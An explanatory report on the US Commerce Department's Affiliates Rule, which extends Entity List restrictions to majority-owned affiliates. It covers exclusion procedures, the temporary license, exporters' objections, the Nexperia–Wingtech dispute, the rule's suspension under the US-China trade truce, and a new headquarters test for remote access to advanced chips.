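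A covered company that wants to be fully exempt from the restrictions must send a written request, with reasons, to the End-User Review Committee, which manages the Entity List, asking it to change the owner's entry to exclude the company. The committee can grant the exclusion if it decides that the company does not pose a significant risk of diverting goods to the listed party. The response from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the agency's final decision, or "final agency action".

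Exclusion is difficult because it takes a unanimous committee vote, so any one department can block a request. Listing an owner, which automatically covers its majority-owned companies, takes only a majority vote. The US-China Business Council said that listed companies had rarely used the existing removal process and had seldom succeeded. It asked BIS to publish criteria for exclusion, such as whether a company operates independently of its owner and takes no part in the activities that led to the owner's listing.

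### The temporary general license

The rule took effect immediately, but BIS issued a temporary general license that authorized certain transactions for about two months without an application. One of its two branches covered shipments to or within countries in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which are US allies and partners, when a covered company was a party to the transaction. For example, an exporter could use it to supply a listed Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Taiwan or Singapore.

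The other branch applied to joint ventures anywhere except in the embargoed countries of groups E:1 and E:2. The venture needed a partner headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, and that partner could not itself be listed or covered. A factory in China owned equally by a listed Chinese company and an unlisted American company would have qualified.

The license lifted only the requirements that a company faced because of owners on the Entity List or the MEU List. It did not help companies that the rule covered because of SDN owners, and exporters still had to comply with any other license requirement for the same goods. It applied only to unlisted affiliates, so it did not cover a listed party's own foreign branches.

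BIS gave two expiry dates for the temporary license. The summary of dates at the top of the Federal Register notice lists November 28, 2025, 60 days after BIS made the rule public, but the text added to the EAR lists December 1. The later date was probably binding because it is in the regulation itself, though a cautious exporter would have stopped using the license on November 28. The conflict had no practical effect, since BIS suspended the whole rule, including the temporary license, on November 10. If the suspension ends and BIS has not changed the text, the ownership test will return but the temporary license will already have expired.

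### Does Treasury's model fit export licensing?

The US-China Business Council argued that OFAC's model "does not translate cleanly" to the EAR. It said OFAC blocks property based on a single list and the government's ownership research. BIS, by contrast, runs a licensing system with several lists and different terms for different parties, and leaves companies to trace ownership in countries that disclose little. The Council said exporters were halting even harmless sales, including medical supplies, because they could not get ownership information.

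Part of this comparison is too generous to OFAC, because its sectoral sanctions use a separate list and ownership test. OFAC also leaves much of the research to exporters. BIS noted in the preamble that OFAC's guidance on particular companies does not replace an exporter's own checks.

A stronger objection is that Entity List entries carry different license terms. Under OFAC's blocking rule, an exporter who finds that one blocked person owns half of a customer can usually stop looking, because the customer is blocked whoever holds the rest. Under the BIS rule, the exporter has to keep looking for other listed owners, because even one with 5 percent could replace case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, remove a license exception or extend the license requirement to foreign-made goods. BIS's reply that exporters should already be doing this analysis for OFAC does not address that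 extra work.

BIS had pointed to commercial screening tools, but the Council answered that vendors were not ready when the rule took effect and were charging six-figure fees for ownership screening. Both accepted that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries. BIS concluded that exporters should be more cautious, while the Council argued for limiting exporters' liability.

The Council's comment also contains a mistake that shows how easily exporters can misread the test. In its example, one listed company owns 25 percent of a joint venture and another listed owner holds 30 percent. The Council wrote that if a third listed party owned half of the first company, that company's stake would count as only 12.5 percent, for a total of 42.5 percent. BIS would count the full 25 percent because the company is itself listed, so the rule would cover the venture at 55 percent. OFAC's method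 also gives 55 percent, so the mistake suggests that experience with Treasury's rule prepares exporters less well than BIS assumed.

To make the rule workable, the Council proposed a safe harbor, which would protect exporters from liability if they took specified steps. For less sensitive goods, an exporter would obtain company registry records, a report from a reputable data provider and a sworn statement from the customer. If nothing contradicted these documents, the exporter could rely on them for 365 days. This would protect honest exporters from an impossible standard of proof. But it would also help a listed party that hid its stake well, and a customer planning to divert goods might readily sign a false statement.

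The Council also wanted the footnotes to apply only if a single footnoted owner held at least half of the company or otherwise controlled it. A 5 percent stake would then no longer change the rules for foreign-made goods. But two footnote 4 parties could each own 30 percent of a venture and avoid the footnote if neither controlled it. Adding up the stakes of owners with the same footnote would prevent a small stake alone from triggering the footnote without creating that loophole.

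## The rule's reach, its six weeks in force and its suspension

The published estimates of how many companies the Affiliates Rule covers come from firms that sell ownership data and benefit commercially from high estimates. Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon (2025) expected it to cover thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in trade and finance hubs such as the European Union, Singapore and the United States, though the rule as issued does not cover the US subsidiaries.

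WireScreen (2025), which tracks Chinese companies, gave a more specific figure of over 20,000 Chinese entities. It used ownership records from October 18, 2025, combined the stakes of different restricted owners, and counted indirect holdings. Since roughly 1,300 parties on the Entity List were connected to China, WireScreen described the increase as more than fifteenfold. But the 20,000 includes closed and revoked entities, which are unlikely to be buying anything, and WireScreen did not give a figure without them. It also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so the affected companies probably belong to a minority of large corporate families.

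Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) put the worldwide total at "tens of thousands" in one place and "thousands" in another, and gave no method for either. Its two case studies are more useful. Latamfiberhome is an Ecuadorian cable company whose name and English website give no sign of a foreign parent, but Ecuadorian corporate records show that Fiberhome, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2020, owns 51 percent of it. After the full invasion of Ukraine, Harxon, a Chinese satellite communications company, sent Russian buyers more than 60 shipments of goods on a list of high-priority items. BIS had listed Harxon's majority owner, Beijing BDStar, in May 2024, but not Harxon itself.

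### BIS's forecast

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 more license applications and 35 more exclusion requests a year. The itemized exclusion requests sum to 35 (30 for the Entity List and 5 for the MEU List), but the itemized applications do not sum to 245. The Federal Register preamble lists the applications as follows.

| Part of the rule | Extra applications a year |
|---|---|
| Ownership test for the Entity List | 170 |
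| Foreign direct product rules | 5 |
| Ownership test for the MEU List | 30 |
| Ownership test for SDNs | 55 |
| Sum of these parts | 260 |
| Saving from the temporary general license, first year only | −10 |
| First-year total | 250 |

The difference is too small to matter much. BIS may have left out the five applications for the foreign direct product rules, which would give exactly 245, but it does not show its calculation.

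The number of applications, 245, seems low for 20,000 companies. This may be partly because many of those companies never buy anything subject to the EAR, and partly because exporters who expect a denial drop the customer instead of applying.

The forecast is also a poor guide to the total burden. BIS estimates that submitting an application takes 29.4 minutes and an exclusion request takes 15 hours, or about 120 and 525 hours a year for all applicants together. Exporters complained mostly about having to find out who owns their customers, which they must do even when it turns out that they don't need a license.

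### Six weeks in force

BIS softened the rule's effect during the 42 days it was in force. Goods already on their way to a port on September 29 could continue under the old rules if they arrived by October 29. The temporary general license covered many other sales, so the full restrictions fell mainly on companies that did not qualify for it, such as wholly owned subsidiaries in China. BIS did not report in either suspension notice how many license applications it received in those weeks.

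China's Ministry of Commerce called the rule "extremely malicious" and promised measures to protect Chinese companies, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In October, China greatly expanded its export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. The new controls added five elements, processing equipment, and some battery and graphite materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the controls also applied for the first time to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as US rules apply to foreign-made chips.

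The timing suggests that China imposed its October controls in retaliation for the rule, but does not prove it. China had already introduced rare earth controls in April 2025, months before the rule, and the two governments were also fighting over tariffs. They later suspended the rule and the October controls as part of the same deal. This shows they were willing to trade one for the other, but they could have done that even if the rule had not prompted the controls.

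### Nexperia and Wingtech

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows the same difficulty in more detail. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia. On September 30, the day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, to intervene in the company. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) gave the reason as "serious governance shortcomings" and the aim as keeping Nexperia's products available in an emergency, but did not cite the American rule.

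The rule probably still affected the timing of the Dutch intervention. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the ministry acted one day after it became clear that the new restrictions would apply to the company. It also reports that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and avoid the restrictions.

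But American pressure on Nexperia predated the rule. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes minutes, which a Dutch court included in its ruling, of a June 12 meeting where American officials told their Dutch counterparts it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced". Nexperia's own managers also had complaints and petitioned the court. After an emergency hearing on October 7, the court found valid reasons to doubt that Zhang was managing the company soundly and suspended him, as Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reported.

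Nexperia was still subject to the rule after Zhang's suspension because the rule depends on ownership, and Wingtech still owned the company even though the court had restricted its control. To escape the rule, Nexperia would have needed an exclusion from the End-User Review Committee, which considers the risk of diversion to the listed owner. That might explain why American officials cared so much about who ran Nexperia.

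European carmakers feared a chip shortage because China had blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The rule was not the direct cause, since the temporary general license still allowed American shipments to Nexperia in the Netherlands. Wingtech said that any deal to restart the exports had to include Zhang's return, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia's Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025).

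The dispute also continued after BIS suspended the rule on November 10. Nine days later, the Dutch government suspended its own order, citing constructive talks with China in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), but the court's measures remained. Nexperia's Dutch entity stopped supplying wafers to its Chinese operations, and Wingtech's revenue fell 94 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

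In November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese litigation, with penalties of up to 300 million euros. Wingtech said it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia were also preparing to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake. If the Affiliates Rule returned, a sale would take Nexperia outside the ownership test only if it reduced the combined stake of Wingtech and any other listed owners to below 50 percent.

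### The suspension

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the rule's suspension on October 30, 2025, after President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. In early November, a White House fact sheet confirmed that the United States would suspend the rule for one year from November 10, as Kharon reported. China suspended its October rare earth controls for a year.

BIS carried out the American side with a stay, which formally suspends a rule without repealing it. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed every change the rule had made to the EAR and scheduled them to return automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS said it would use the year to keep evaluating the national security and foreign policy interests at stake.

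Although the deal was with China, the stay applied to every country, so it also lifted the ownership test for subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, which Kharon had found to be one of the two largest groups. BIS did not explain why the stay covered every country, and its notice does not mention China.

In September 2026 Bessent signaled an extension. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9, extended the suspension by about two months. Its summary says the suspension runs "through" January 10, 2027, but its formal dates section says "until" that day, so the rule could return on January 10 or January 11. January 11 is likelier, because the first notice also said "until November 9" and scheduled the rule to return on November 10, but a cautious exporter would be ready by January 10.

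BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before either the stay or the extension, but said it would do so in future rulemakings. The version due to return in January is therefore the same one exporters criticized in their October 2025 comments.

China extended several suspensions of its own on November 9. Its October rare earth controls are now suspended until January 10 as well, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported, and its suspension of measures against others on its unreliable entity list. Those measures bar companies from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China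 extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

A separate Chinese suspension runs slightly longer, to January 27. It covers a ban in principle on exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026).

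### Was the rule worth trading?

Bessent's reason for extending the suspension was that the two governments were still working toward a broader deal. There is a practical case for the extension, because the United States depends on Chinese rare earths and the rule's benefits are uncertain. BIS did not say how many diversions the rule would prevent. The suspension also relieved exporters of the burdens the US-China Business Council had described and gave them time to build screening systems.

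However, the United States got only part of what it needed. China did not suspend its April 2025 controls, which require exporters to get a license for seven other rare earths. These include dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for the magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. A defender of the deal could reply that those controls predated the Affiliates Rule, so a return to the position of September 2025 would not have removed them.

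The case against the trade is that the suspension again makes it easy for listed companies to buy through unlisted affiliates, a practice that Heid, the former BIS nominee, and Axelrod, the former BIS enforcement official, had discussed. The suspension also gives listed companies time to reduce their stakes in affiliates to 49 percent before the ownership test returns.

BIS's own reasoning makes the suspension harder for the administration to defend. In September 2025 BIS determined, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, that the legally distinct standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security and foreign policy interests. Six weeks later it restored that standard without saying that its assessment had changed. The suspension may still be justified, because a government can accept one security risk to reduce another. But the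 case for it depends on what the United States gets from China, and weakens if the talks drag on without a deal.

### What exporters must still do

During the stay, the legally distinct standard applies again. Fiberhome's listing does not require an American company to get a license to sell to Latamfiberhome, because the Ecuadorian company is a separate legal entity and BIS has not listed it. Red Flag 29 is also suspended, so an exporter who knows that a company has a listed owner, but not how large the owner's stake is, doesn't need a license for that reason alone.

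The exporter still cannot use Latamfiberhome to supply Fiberhome. BIS's FAQs, which Kharon quotes, warn that a sale to an unlisted company would likely violate export controls if that company acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed one. BIS also encourages exporters who know a customer is a listed company's affiliate to take extra steps to make sure the goods are not ultimately meant for the listed company. If Latamfiberhome ordered far more equipment than it could plausibly use, the exporter would have to find out why before shipping. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also still applies.

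The stay does not appear to excuse earlier violations. It took effect on November 10, 2025, and BIS did not make it retroactive, so an exporter who sold to a covered company without a required license that October could presumably still be penalized.

Exporters with long delivery times also have to plan for the rule's return. The original allowance for goods in transit ended on October 29, 2025. Unless BIS adds a new one, a shipment that is legal when it leaves port in early January could need a license before it reaches the customer.

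### A headquarters test for advanced chips

BIS has continued to tighten controls on Chinese companies during the truce. A week after extending the stay, it released its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bessent's Treasury Department wrote that rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS (2026).

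The remote access rule covers chips for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or embargoed countries such as China. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts even if nobody in its corporate family is on a list, although the Affiliates Rule would not cover it. If a listed Singapore company with no parent in any of these places wholly owned a Brazilian subsidiary, the Affiliates Rule would cover the subsidiary but the headquarters test would not.

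BIS reviews applications under the new rule case by case, whereas most Entity List parties face a presumption of denial. A data center that starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips have arrived needs a license then, and data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers use to suggest products.

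A headquarters is usually easier to find than a complete list of shareholders, and the test does not require an exporter to add up stakes. Ownership research is still necessary, however. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check whether persons in Macau or the embargoed countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers.
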